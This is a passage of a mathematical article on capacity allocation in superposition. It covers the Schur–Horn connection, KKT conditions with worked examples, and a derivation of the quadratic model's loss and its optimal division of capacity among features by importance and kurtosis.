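Scherlis and colleagues prove this result from scratch and cite no earlier work on it, but it is a special case of the Schur–Horn theorem. According to this classical theorem, a symmetric matrix can have a given diagonal and given eigenvalues exactly when the eigenvalues majorize the diagonal entries. This means that the two lists have the same total and that, for every m, the m largest diagonal entries add up to no more than the m largest eigenvalues do.

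If WWᵀ = I, the matrix M = WᵀW has D eigenvalues equal to 1 and N − D equal to 0, and its diagonal entries are the capacities. The m largest eigenvalues add up to m, or to D if m is larger than D. For any capacities between 0 and 1 with a total of D, the m largest add up to no more than this, so the theorem guarantees a matrix M with these eigenvalues and those capacities on its diagonal. We can then recover W from M.

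This is also the known existence result for tight frames with prescribed lengths. *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014) gives the general result that vectors with prescribed lengths and a prescribed spectrum for F exist if and only if the eigenvalues majorize the squared lengths. For a tight frame, all D eigenvalues equal λ, so the condition reduces to n_i ≤ λ for every feature and Σn_i = Dλ. Dividing by λ gives C_i ≤ 1 and ΣC_i = D, the limits in the capacity account. Frame theorists proved such results before recognising them as the Schur–Horn theorem.

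In this case, M is an orthogonal projection, and there is a theorem specifically about the diagonals of projections. Richard Kadison called the existence half of this theorem the carpenter's theorem. *Towards the Carpenter's Theorem* (2008) explains that the name refers to the converse of Pythagoras' theorem, which lets a carpenter check a right angle by measuring lengths. In finite dimensions, the carpenter's theorem is a special case of the Schur–Horn theorem.

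Network weights are real numbers, so the capacity account needs the result for real matrices rather than complex ones. *Constructive proof of the Carpenter's Theorem* (Bownik and Jasper, 2013) covers the real case, which Kadison's original proof did not. The argument by Scherlis and colleagues also works with real numbers, because the splits are ordinary rotations and real rows can complete the square matrix.

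### Using the leverage score as the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues also consider an alternative definition of capacity that equals the leverage score. They rescale the layer along the eigenvectors of F until all directions are equally crowded, with λ = 1, and then take the squared length of the embedding vector. The rescaling divides each q_e by λ_e, so the new capacity is Σ_e q_e/λ_e = ℓ_i.

The two definitions agree for every efficient embedding but can differ considerably for others. For the vectors at 60°, the original definition gives each feature 0.8 of a dimension, while the alternative gives each a full dimension. Under the alternative definition, the shares add up to D whenever the embedding vectors span the layer, even if they are spread unevenly.

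Its main advantage is a closer connection to decoding. A result that Shi and colleagues review supports the suspected link with the best linear readout, at least for uncorrelated features with equal variances. For these features, applying the best linear readout to Wx gives Px, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of W and its diagonal entries P_ii are the leverage scores ℓ_i. Because P² = P, the squared correlation between x_i and its reading is (P_ii)²/(P²)_ii = P_ii = ℓ_i. The leverage score is therefore the fraction of a feature's variance that the best linear readout can explain.

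For an efficient embedding, the simple readout Wᵀ is the best linear readout, up to a rescaling of each block. In the triangle, the reading of the first feature has an average squared error of 1/2. Multiplying the reading by 2/3 reduces the error to 1/3, which equals 1 − ℓ_1, the least that a linear readout can achieve.

The alternative definition has drawbacks too. Scherlis and colleagues note that it is a somewhat more discontinuous function of W. Suppose two vectors of length 1 are 1° apart. Both leverage scores are 1, because a linear decoder can still separate the features exactly. If the vectors coincide, both scores drop to 1/2. The original capacities change smoothly and are about 0.5001 at 1°. The high leverage score is also misleading if the layer's values are noisy, because the decoder has to magnify tiny differences to separate features 1° apart, which multiplies noise in the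 relevant direction by about 57.

The alternative definition also doesn't identify wasteful arrangements, because almost every W has a total leverage of D. A total of D therefore no longer implies that the features form orthogonal blocks or tight frames. The choice of definition makes little difference for the quadratic model, because the best W is efficient and the two definitions give the same values there. Scherlis and colleagues were not sure whether the derivatives also match, and they left open which definition would be more useful in more realistic models.

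## When is a division of capacity the best one?

A capacity budget can be divided in infinitely many ways, and the best division is the one with the lowest loss. Finding it is a problem of allocating a fixed supply among competing uses, so *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the work of Scherlis and colleagues as a constrained-allocation framework. The conditions for the best division take the same form for every network that satisfies two assumptions.

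### From weights to capacities

The loss depends on the whole weight matrix W, not just on the capacities, so Scherlis and colleagues minimise it in two stages. A second set of variables, S, describes everything about W that the capacities don't determine, such as its overall scale. For each division of capacity, they first find the S that gives the lowest loss. This defines a function L(C_1, …, C_N), the lowest loss of any W with those capacities. They then minimise L over the capacities.

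The linear autoencoder provides a small example. Suppose two features of importance 1 share one dimension, and their embedding vectors have squared lengths n_1 and n_2. The loss is

(1 − n_1)² + (1 − n_2)² + 2n_1n_2 = 1 + (1 − n_1 − n_2)².

If both vectors have length 1, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 and the loss is 2. If both squared lengths are 1/2, the capacities are still 1/2 but the loss is 1, the lowest possible, so L(1/2, 1/2) = 1.

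We can define S in several ways, and the effect of extra capacity on the loss with S held constant depends on which definition we choose. Minimising over S first also removes this dependence.

The second stage is the problem

minimise L(C_1, …, C_N)

subject to 0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1 for every i, and Σ_i C_i ≤ D.

Scherlis and colleagues assume that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that for every division of capacity within these limits, there is a W that produces it.

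The second assumption is stronger than necessary, and it is false for some divisions that leave part of the budget unused. For example, no W in two dimensions gives three features capacities of 1, 1/2 and 0. The first feature would be orthogonal to the others and the third would have a zero vector, so the second would overlap with no other feature and have a capacity of 1. We only need the divisions that add up to exactly D, and all of these are realisable. For any W with a smaller total, some division that adds up to D gives every feature at least as much capacity, and by the first assumption its loss is no higher. We can therefore look for the best division among those with ΣC_i = D.

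Neither assumption refers to the formula for C_i. The same reasoning would work for any other measure of capacity that satisfies both of them.

### Moving capacity between features

Let m_i = −∂L/∂C_i be the marginal value of capacity for feature i, meaning how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. If we take a small amount ε from feature j and give it to feature i, the total stays at D and the loss changes by about

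ε(m_j − m_i).

At the best division, no such exchange can lower the loss. So if feature i has room for more capacity and feature j has some to give up, m_i can't exceed m_j.

Two features with fractional shares can exchange capacity in either direction, so their marginal values must be equal. Call this common value μ. A feature with a full dimension can only give capacity up, so its marginal value must be at least μ, or the exchange would be worthwhile. A feature with none can only receive it, so its marginal value must be at most μ. In symbols,

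m_i ≤ μ if C_i = 0,

m_i = μ if 0 < C_i < 1,

m_i ≥ μ if C_i = 1.

If no feature has a fractional share, μ can be any number between the highest marginal value among the features at 0 and the lowest among those at 1.

Calculus gives the same conditions. Without constraints, we would look for a point where all the derivatives of L are zero. With constraints, as Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Constrained Convex Optimization*, explain, the conditions instead relate the derivatives of the function to those of the constraints. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. To apply them here, we add a term for each constraint to the loss:

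L + μ(Σ_i C_i − D) − Σ_i α_iC_i + Σ_i β_i(C_i − 1).

The numbers μ, α_i and β_i are Lagrange multipliers, and none of them can be negative. Setting the derivative with respect to C_i to zero gives

m_i = μ − α_i + β_i.

A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. So α_i is zero unless C_i = 0, and β_i is zero unless C_i = 1, which leaves the three cases above.

### An example with four features

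Suppose four features share two dimensions, and the loss is

L = Σ_i a_i(1 − C_i)(3 − C_i)/2,

with a_i equal to 6, 3, 2 and 1. This loss is made up for illustration and doesn't come from a particular network. The marginal value of capacity for feature i is a_i(2 − C_i), which falls from 2a_i to a_i as the feature's share grows from 0 to 1. Returns therefore diminish for every feature.

For a given μ, the conditions set feature i's share to 1 if a_i is at least μ, 0 if 2a_i is at most μ, and 2 − μ/a_i otherwise. At μ = 5, the shares are 1, 1/3, 0 and 0, which add up to less than the budget of 2. At μ = 3, they are 1, 1, 1/2 and 0, which add up to more. The shares add up to exactly 2 at μ = 3.6.

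| Feature | a_i | Marginal value at C_i = 0 | Marginal value at C_i = 1 | Best share | Marginal value at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The loss at this division is 4.4. Giving the first two features a full dimension each raises it to 4.5, because the last bit of capacity is worth only 3 to the second feature and would be worth 4 to the third. Equal shares of 1/2 give a loss of 7.5.

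Two of the four features end up at a limit even though returns diminish for all of them. The first gets a capacity of 1 because its marginal value is above 3.6 over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the fourth gets 0 because its marginal value is always below 3.6. Scherlis and colleagues use this to explain why many features in toy models have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

According to Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, a multiplier also measures how fast the lowest achievable loss falls as we loosen its constraint. Here, μ is the reduction in loss per unit of added capacity when the budget grows slightly. In a convex problem, adding a whole dimension reduces the loss by at most μ. In the example, a third dimension would reduce the loss by 2.9, from 4.4 to 1.5. Removing one of the two dimensions would raise it from 4.4 to 9, an increase of 4.6, which is more than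 μ.

### Older rules of the same form

Economists call the condition for fractional shares the equimarginal principle. Hermann Heinrich Gossen stated it in 1854 in a book translated as *The Laws of Human Relations and the Rules of Human Action Derived Therefrom*. A consumer with a fixed income does best when the last unit of money spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. Otherwise, the consumer could gain by moving money from one good to another. When goods have different prices, this means that marginal utility divided by price is the same for each good. Every feature draws on the capacity budget at the same rate, so the conditions for capacity contain no prices.

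Communications engineers use a similar rule to divide transmission power among parallel channels. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, describes the problem as maximising the total communication rate Σ log(α_i + x_i) with the total power fixed, where x_i is the power given to channel i and α_i is a number that differs for each channel. The marginal value of power in channel i is 1/(α_i + x_i), so α_i + x_i must be the same for all channels that receive power.

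Boyd and Vandenberghe illustrate the solution with patches of ground at different heights α_i. We pour a fixed amount of water over them, and it settles at a common level, leaving any patch above that level dry. The depth of water on a patch represents the power its channel receives. With one unit of water and heights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the level is 0.75 and the depths are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

Unlike power, capacity has an upper limit for each feature. More importantly, the returns to capacity can increase, whereas the logarithm in the power problem always has diminishing returns. When the returns to capacity increase, the comparison to water finding its level no longer applies.

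### When the conditions are enough

Every minimum satisfies the three conditions, but other divisions can satisfy them too. If the problem is convex, any division that satisfies them is a minimum. A convex problem has a convex loss and a convex set of allowed divisions. The set is convex if the straight line between any two allowed divisions contains only allowed divisions.

The set of allowed divisions is always convex because all the limits are linear inequalities, so whether the problem is convex depends only on L. The set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and straight edges. For three features in two dimensions, it is a cube with one corner cut off. The divisions that use the whole budget form the triangle exposed by the cut, which has corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

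The simplest convex case is a loss that is a sum over features,

L = Σ_i L_i(C_i),

with diminishing returns for every feature. Each L_i is then convex, so its graph never dips below its tangent lines. Suppose C satisfies the three conditions and uses the whole budget. Let C′ be any other allowed division, and let d_i = C′_i − C_i. Then

L_i(C′_i) ≥ L_i(C_i) − m_id_i.

Adding this up over all features gives

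L(C′) − L(C) ≥ −Σ_i m_id_i = Σ_i (μ − m_i)d_i − μΣ_i d_i.

None of the terms (μ − m_i)d_i is negative. For a feature with a fractional share, μ − m_i is zero. For a feature at 1, μ − m_i is zero or negative, and so is d_i, because the feature's share can only fall. For a feature at 0, neither factor is negative. The last term, −μΣd_i, can't be negative either, because C′ can't use more than the whole budget and μ ≥ 0. So L(C′) is at least L(C), and C is a global minimum.

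If the marginal values strictly fall as capacity grows, the best division is also unique, although the weight matrix still isn't.

### Increasing returns

With increasing returns, equal marginal values can mark the worst way to share a dimension. Take two identical features that compete for one dimension, with the loss

L = (1 − C_1²) + (1 − C_2²).

The marginal values are 2C_1 and 2C_2, so they are equal when each feature has half the dimension. The loss is then 1.5. With a split of 0.6 and 0.4, it falls to 1.48. The first feature's marginal value is now 1.2 and the second's is 0.8, so moving more capacity to the first lowers the loss further, until it reaches 1 when the first feature has the whole dimension. The equal split satisfies the conditions, but it has the highest loss of any division of the whole dimension.

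Adding a third identical feature turns this maximum into a saddle, where some exchanges raise the loss and others lower it. Shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 also satisfy all three conditions, with μ = 1, and give a loss of 2.5. Moving 0.1 from the first feature to the third raises the loss to 2.58, but moving it to the second instead lowers the loss to 2.48.

The same reasoning shows that when the loss is a sum over features and returns strictly increase for each of them, the optimum lies at a corner, where D features get a full dimension each and the rest get none. If two features had fractional shares, the loss would follow a curve that bends downwards as we moved capacity from one to the other. It would therefore fall in at least one of the two directions, so the division couldn't be the best one. At most one feature can then have a fractional share, and because the shares add up to the whole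 number D, none can.

The best choice is the D features whose loss falls most when they go from nothing to a full dimension, meaning those with the largest L_i(0) − L_i(1). We can't identify these features from marginal values, and small exchanges may never lead to this choice. With the earlier loss 2(1 − C_1²) + (1 − C_2²), it is best to give the single dimension to the first feature. If the second feature has it instead, the loss is 2. The marginal values there are 0 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so the conditions hold and every small exchange raises the loss. As capacity moves to the first feature, the loss rises to 2.33 and doesn't fall below 2 until that feature has more than two thirds of the dimension.

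Constant returns are the borderline case. In the linear autoencoder with two equally important features, the lowest loss is 1 no matter how the dimension is divided between the features, so every split is equally good.

### Features that affect each other's marginal value

These results depend on the loss being a sum over features. Scherlis and colleagues state without this restriction that increasing returns rule out superposition, but a counterexample is easy to construct. Suppose two features share one dimension and the loss is

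L = 5 − C_1² − C_2² − 3C_1C_2.

The first feature's marginal value is 2C_1 + 3C_2, which rises with its own capacity, and the second feature's marginal value also rises with its own capacity. An equal split still gives a lower loss (3.75) than giving the whole dimension to either feature (4), because each feature's capacity raises the other's marginal value more than its own.

The opposite can also happen. If the loss is

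L = (1 − C_1)² + (1 − C_2)² + 3(1 − C_1)(1 − C_2),

returns diminish for both features, but an equal split gives a loss of 1.25 and a corner gives 1. Here, capacity for one feature makes capacity for the other much less useful, so it is better to serve only one of them.

The general test looks at how the loss curves as capacity moves between two features. Its second derivative along an exchange between features i and j is

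∂²L/∂C_i² + ∂²L/∂C_j² − 2∂²L/∂C_i∂C_j.

At a minimum of the loss, this expression can't be negative for any two features with fractional shares. The last term is zero if the loss is a sum over features, so only each feature's own returns matter. In the first example, the last term is −2 × (−3) = 6, which outweighs the −4 from the increasing returns.

### The problem in the weights

Even when the problem is convex in the capacities, it usually isn't convex in W. Both the quadratic model and the ReLU autoencoder produce the same output if we replace W with −W, so the two matrices have the same loss. The zero matrix is halfway between them. If the loss were convex in W, the zero matrix would have a loss at least as low as theirs for any W, so a network that represents nothing would be optimal.

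Gradient descent adjusts W rather than the capacities, so convexity in the capacities doesn't guarantee that training finds the best division. Shi and colleagues also distinguish the optimum that Scherlis and colleagues calculate from the solution that training reaches.

Rewriting the problem in terms of capacities helps only if we can also carry out the first stage, minimising over everything else in W. That stage can be as hard as the original problem. It is easy in the quadratic model because, once the capacities are fixed, the loss depends only on the squared lengths n_i, and we can find the best length for each feature separately.

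## How does the loss of the quadratic model depend on capacity?

The quadratic model is a one-layer network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares with fewer neurons than the sum has terms. Its inputs are N independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k. The target is

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²,

where v_i, the importance of feature i, is a positive number. The network computes h = Wx, squares each of the D entries of h, and adds up the squares and a bias b:

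ỹ = h_1² + … + h_D² + b.

The loss is the squared error (ỹ − y)², averaged over inputs.

With N neurons, the network could compute y exactly by storing √v_i x_i in neuron i. With fewer, it has to drop some features or let several share neurons. Suppose the target is x_1² + x_2² and the network has a single neuron, which holds x_1 + x_2. The square of this sum is x_1² + x_2² + 2x_1x_2, so the output is exact when at most one feature is active and off by 2x_1x_2 when both are.

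Scherlis and colleagues chose neurons that square their input because this makes the mathematics tractable. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019) note in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* that squaring is a second-order approximation to other activation functions. The target is less special than it looks, because rotating the input axes can put a target with cross-products such as x_1x_2 into the same form. But the new coordinates must also be independent, and rotating independent features usually makes them dependent unless they are Gaussian.

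### Computing instead of compressing

Unlike the ReLU autoencoder, the quadratic model outputs a single number and doesn't have to recover the features. If its one neuron holds x_1 + x_2 and the value is 1, we can't tell which feature is active, but the square is still correct.

Storing features can take far fewer dimensions than computing with them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about features that are either 0 or 1, with only a fixed number active at once. A layer can store N such features in a number of dimensions proportional to log N. But a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width at least proportional to √(N log N) if we must be able to set it up to compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, where the AND of two features is 1 only if both are 1.

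Besides the autoencoder, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to output the absolute value of each feature. This would take two ReLU neurons per feature if every feature had its own neurons, but when the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among features.

The quadratic model computes more than the autoencoder, but Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, object that part of its computation still happens outside superposition. Each feature has its own input coordinate and the output is a single number, so features overlap only in the hidden layer. In their own model, features can already overlap when they enter the layer, which computes the AND of every pair and leaves the results in superposition too. This is closer to what a layer in the middle of a deep network would have to do. Each neuron activates when at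 least two features in a random subset are active, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair gives the AND of that pair.

### Averaging the squared error

Let A be the matrix WᵀW with v_i subtracted from its i-th diagonal entry. Its diagonal entries are A_ii = n_i − v_i, and its other entries are the dot products A_ij = w_i · w_j. The error is then

ỹ − y = Σ_{i,j} A_ij x_i x_j + b.

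Squaring the double sum produces products of four features, x_i x_j x_r x_s, and most of them average to zero. If a feature appears exactly once in a product, independence lets us factor out its mean, which is 0. This removes terms of the form x_1x_2x_3x_4, x_1²x_2x_3 and x_1³x_2. The last of these vanishes even if x_1³ has a nonzero mean, so the features' distribution doesn't need to be symmetric.

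Only two kinds of product remain. The average of x_i⁴ is k, and the average of x_i²x_j² is 1 × 1 = 1 for two different features. (Zero correlation between features would not be enough for this step. If two features are never active together, for example, x_i²x_j² is always 0.)

The fourth powers come from squaring the diagonal terms. The products x_i²x_j² arise when we multiply two different diagonal terms, or when we multiply an off-diagonal term by itself or by its mirror image A_ji x_j x_i. Including the terms with the bias, the expected loss is

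L = kΣ_i A_ii² + Σ_{i≠j} A_ii A_jj + 2Σ_{i≠j} A_ij² + 2bΣ_i A_ii + b².

The second sum equals (Σ_i A_ii)² − Σ_i A_ii², and combining its first part with the bias terms completes a square:

L = (k − 1)Σ_i A_ii² + 2Σ_{i≠j} A_ij² + (b + Σ_i A_ii)².

The best bias makes the last square zero, so b = −Σ_i A_ii = Σ_i v_i − Σ_i n_i. This choice corrects the average of the output, because the target averages Σ_i v_i and the squared neurons together average Σ_i n_i. What remains is

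L = (k − 1)Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

Scherlis and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix. Three intermediate lines misprint the bias term as 2bΣ_i A_ii² instead of 2bΣ_i A_ii, but the last line is correct.

Gamarnik and colleagues derived an equivalent formula three years earlier for a different purpose. They studied how a network of squared neurons learns to imitate another such network, and their networks have no bias. For features with variance 1, their expected loss is

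(Σ_i A_ii)² + 2Σ_{i,j} A_ij² + (k − 3)Σ_i A_ii².

The middle sum includes the diagonal, so the coefficient of A_ii² outside the first square is 2 + (k − 3) = k − 1. The best bias removes the first square, and the two results agree. The bounds also imply that a network with fewer neurons than features can't reach zero loss. Its loss is at least v² times the smaller of k − 1 and 2, where v is the smallest importance.

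### Two kinds of error

The first part of the loss measures the error in the output's coefficient on each x_i². The target contains v_i x_i² and the output contains n_i x_i², so ideally the squared length of the embedding vector, n_i, would equal the importance, v_i. The factor k − 1 is the variance of x_i². If k were 1, its lowest possible value, x_i² would always be 1, the target would be constant, and the bias alone could match it.

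The other part comes from products of different features. The output contains 2(w_i · w_j)x_i x_j for each pair, while the target contains no such products. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated correlations", because the covariance with x_i x_j is 2(w_i · w_j) for the output and 0 for the target. The variance of x_i x_j is always 1, so k doesn't appear in this part.

With two features of importance 1 and one neuron, storing only x_1 gives w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 0. The output includes x_1² but omits x_2², so the loss is k − 1. Storing x_1 + x_2 gives both squares correctly but adds an error of 2x_1x_2, whose average square is 4. A feature that is zero 80% of the time and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero has kurtosis k = 9. For such features, the loss is 8 when storing one feature and 4 when storing the sum. If k is 2, the losses are 1 and 4, so storing one feature is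 better.

### Interference and capacity

The second part of the loss contains a dot product for every pair of features. We can rewrite it using the definition of capacity,

C_i = n_i² / (n_i² + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)²),

which we solve for the interference:

Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² = n_i²/C_i − n_i².

Adding this up over all features gives the sum over i ≠ j in the loss. Each pair appears twice on both sides, once for each of its two features. The loss becomes

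L = (k − 1)Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² − 2Σ_i n_i² + 2Σ_i n_i²/C_i.

For an ignored feature, C_i and n_i are both 0, and we count n_i²/C_i as 0.

Scherlis and colleagues call this form surprising. Interference is a relation between two features, yet it enters the loss only through each feature's own capacity. With 400 features, there are 79,800 dot products between pairs, and the formula replaces them with 400 capacities. Which features overlap, and at what angles, matters only through these capacities. For instance, the cube and the square antiprism with capacities of 3/8 have the same loss in this model if their vectors have the same lengths. The sign of a dot product doesn't matter either, unlike in the ReLU autoencoder.

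We can check the formula on three features of importance 1 in two dimensions with k = 9. If their embedding vectors form a triangle and have squared length n, each dot product is −n/2, and there are six ordered pairs. The original formula gives

8 × 3(n − 1)² + 2 × 6 × n²/4 = 24(n − 1)² + 3n².

Each feature has a capacity of 2/3, so the new formula gives 24(n − 1)² − 6n² + 9n², which is the same.

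The loss is now a sum over features, which is the simplest case of the allocation problem, but it still depends on both the capacities and the lengths n_i.

### The best length for each feature

Feature i contributes

(k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² + 2n_i²(1/C_i − 1)

to the loss. A longer embedding vector brings n_i closer to v_i, but it also increases the interference unless the feature has a full dimension. To find the best length for a given capacity, we set the derivative with respect to n_i to zero:

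2(k − 1)(n_i − v_i) + 4n_i(1/C_i − 1) = 0,

n_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3) + 2/C_i).

This is a minimum whenever k is above 1, since the contribution is then a quadratic in n_i with a positive leading coefficient. When the feature has a full dimension, n_i equals v_i. When it has less, the best vector is shorter, which underestimates the feature's effect but reduces interference. For k = 9 and half a dimension, n_i is 0.8v_i.

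Scherlis and colleagues go straight from this length to the derivative of the loss, but it is useful to substitute the length back into the feature's contribution first. A little algebra gives

L_i(C_i) = 2(k − 1)v_i²(1 − C_i) / ((k − 3)C_i + 2).

This reduced loss depends only on the feature's own importance and capacity, and on the kurtosis. At C_i = 0 it is (k − 1)v_i², the variance of v_i x_i², which is the part of the target that the network leaves out. At C_i = 1 it is zero. Because importance is squared, ignoring a feature with twice the importance adds four times as much loss. In the autoencoder, importance multiplies a feature's error directly, so doubling the importance only doubles the loss.

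In the example with two features and one neuron, equal shares give each feature a reduced loss of 1.6 when k is 9, for a total of 3.2. Storing x_1 + x_2 at full length gives a loss of 4, so shortening the vectors lowers the loss by a fifth. The total is still above 2, the lower limit that the bounds of Gamarnik and colleagues imply.

### Marginal value and convexity

Differentiating the reduced loss gives the marginal value of capacity:

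−∂L/∂C_i = 2(k − 1)²v_i² / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)².

We can also derive the marginal value more quickly. If we hold the lengths fixed, the only term in the loss that contains C_i is 2n_i²/C_i, so the marginal value is 2n_i²/C_i². The best length changes with capacity, but this doesn't affect the derivative, because a small change from the best length leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Substituting the best length into 2n_i²/C_i² gives the formula above.

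The marginal value is positive for every k above 1, so extra capacity always lowers the reduced loss. This table lists both quantities for a feature of importance 1.

| Capacity | Reduced loss, k = 2 | Marginal value, k = 2 | Reduced loss, k = 3 | Marginal value, k = 3 | Reduced loss, k = 9 | Marginal value, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 1/4 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.43 | 10.4 |
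| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 5.12 |
| 3/4 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first quarter of a dimension removes more than half of the loss when k = 9 but only about a seventh when k = 2, where the last quarter removes the most.

All three marginal-value columns end at 2. In general, the marginal value goes from (k − 1)²v_i²/2 at zero capacity to 2v_i² at a full dimension, where it no longer depends on the kurtosis k. When a feature is just short of a full dimension, n_i is almost exactly v_i, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from products of different features, which k doesn't affect. Kurtosis determines whether the curve rises or falls, and importance only scales it by v_i².

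The second derivative of the reduced loss shows this directly:

∂²L/∂C_i² = 4(k − 1)²(k − 3)v_i² / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)³.

The denominator is positive for every k above 1 and every capacity from 0 to 1, so the second derivative has the same sign as k − 3. When k is above 3, returns diminish for every feature and the problem is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best division of capacity. When k is 3, the reduced loss is a straight line, 2v_i²(1 − C_i), which is still convex. When k is below 3, returns increase for every feature, and the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or none.

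### Can a weight matrix have these lengths?

We chose the best length for each feature separately, but there may be no W with all of these lengths and the given capacities. Suppose two features of importance 1 share one dimension, with capacities of 0.8 and 0.2. On a single line, squared lengths are proportional to capacities, so n_1 must be four times n_2. But with k = 9, the formula gives n_1 = 0.94 and n_2 = 0.5. The reduced losses add up to 4.47, while the lowest loss any W with these capacities can reach is 5.47.

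The sum of the reduced losses is therefore a lower bound on the loss for each division of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues minimise this bound first, then check that some W reaches the minimum. Such a W is optimal because no loss can be lower than the minimum of the bound.

For k above 3, the check succeeds because the marginal value is 2n_i²/C_i². At the best division, all features with fractional shares have equal marginal values, so they also have the same ratio n_i/C_i = λ. Their squared lengths are therefore λC_i, which is the relation that holds within a single tight frame. The fractional shares add up to a whole number, since the total is D and every other share is 0 or 1, so a tight frame with these capacities exists. Features with a full dimension can have squared lengths v_i without affecting any other feature.

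When k is 3 or less, one best division gives D features a full dimension each and the rest none. Orthogonal embedding vectors with squared lengths v_i produce this division.

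## Which features get a full dimension, a share or nothing?

In the quadratic model, how much capacity a feature gets depends on how its importance v_i compares with a number λ that is the same for all features. When the kurtosis k is above 3, a feature gets a full dimension if v_i is at least λ and nothing if v_i is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Features with importances in between share the remaining dimensions.

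### Solving for the shares

At the best division, all features with fractional shares have the same marginal value of capacity, μ. In this model, that means

2(k − 1)²v_i² / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)² = μ.

We write μ as 2λ², with λ positive. Dividing by 2 and taking square roots gives

(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2) = λ,

and solving for the capacity gives

C_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3).

This number is above 1 if v_i is greater than λ, and below 0 if v_i is less than 2λ/(k − 1). In those cases we replace it with 1 or 0.

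This division satisfies the conditions for a minimum. A feature with a full dimension has a marginal value of 2v_i², which must be at least 2λ², so v_i is at least λ. A feature with no capacity has a marginal value of (k − 1)²v_i²/2, which must be at most 2λ², so v_i is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Because the problem is strictly convex for k above 3, no other division satisfies the conditions.

Scherlis and colleagues, who derived this solution, describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, but the multiplier of the capacity budget is the marginal value μ, which equals 2λ². In their general treatment of capacity, they use λ for that multiplier. The shares are correct either way, but the value of a little extra capacity here is given by 2λ², not λ.

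λ also has a geometric meaning. Since the marginal value is also 2n_i²/C_i², λ is the common ratio n_i/C_i of the features that share, which makes it the crowding of the shared directions. A feature with a dimension to itself has n_i = v_i, so the crowding of its direction is v_i. In other words, a feature gets its own dimension if its importance is at least as large as the crowding of the shared dimensions.

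Substituting the formula for C_i into n_i = λC_i gives

n_i = ((k − 1)v_i − 2λ) / (k − 3).

This is smaller than v_i by 2(λ − v_i)/(k − 3), so among the features that share dimensions, the network underestimates the less important ones by a larger amount.

### How different can sharing features be?

Features that share dimensions have importances between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, so the largest importance is less than (k − 1)/2 times the smallest. When the kurtosis k is 9, this factor is 4, so a feature with importance 5 never shares a dimension with one of importance 1, whatever the other features are.

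The same factor determines whether any features share dimensions. If we rank the features by importance and the D-th is at least (k − 1)/2 times as important as the next, we can choose λ so that the first D features have importance at least λ and the rest have importance at most 2λ/(k − 1). The first D then get a full dimension each and the rest get nothing. If the ratio is smaller, no such λ exists, and some features must share. Even when kurtosis is high, a large enough ratio between the D-th feature's importance and the next one's therefore prevents superposition in this model.

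Only ratios of importances matter for the shares. If we double every v_i, λ doubles too, and all the capacities stay the same.

### Finding λ

Finally, we choose λ so that the capacities add up to D. As λ rises, each feature's capacity falls or stays at a limit, so the total never increases. If λ equals the smallest importance, every feature gets a full dimension and the total is N, which is more than D. If λ equals (k − 1)/2 times the largest importance, no feature gets any capacity. The right value lies in between, and we can find it by bisection. We try the midpoint, keep the upper half of the interval if the total is above D and the lower half if it is below, and repeat.

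Many other allocation problems have this structure, and there are faster methods for solving them. Patriksson and Strömberg (2015), in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, survey and test methods for minimizing a sum of convex losses, one per variable, with a shared budget and limits on each variable. One family uses breakpoints, the values of the multiplier at which a variable reaches one of its limits. Here, feature i stops being full when λ rises above v_i, and its share reaches zero when λ reaches (k − 1)v_i/2. We can sort these 2N breakpoints and find the two neighbours between which the total allocation passes D to learn which features get a full dimension, a share or nothing.

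Once we know this, λ has an explicit formula. Suppose F features are full and m features share, and the importances of the sharing features add up to S. The budget is

F + ((k − 1)S/λ − 2m) / (k − 3) = D,

which gives

λ = (k − 1)S / ((k − 3)(D − F) + 2m).

With only a few features, it is easiest to guess the three groups, calculate λ, and check that every feature is in the right group. If the guess is wrong, we set any share above 1 to 1 and any share below 0 to 0, then add up the shares. If the total is below D, the trial λ is too high. Lowering it can only increase the shares, so all the features at 1 will stay there. If the total is above D, the trial λ is too low. Raising it can only reduce the shares, so all the features at 0 will stay there. We can then fix those features and solve a smaller problem for the rest.

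Patriksson and Strömberg call this fixing of variables "pegging". The fastest method they tested was their improved version of a pegging method. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of variables, up to 30 million, so the best division in the quadratic model would be easy to compute even with millions of features.

If no features share, a whole range of λ gives the same division. This isn't a problem, since we only need the capacities.

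### Four features in two dimensions

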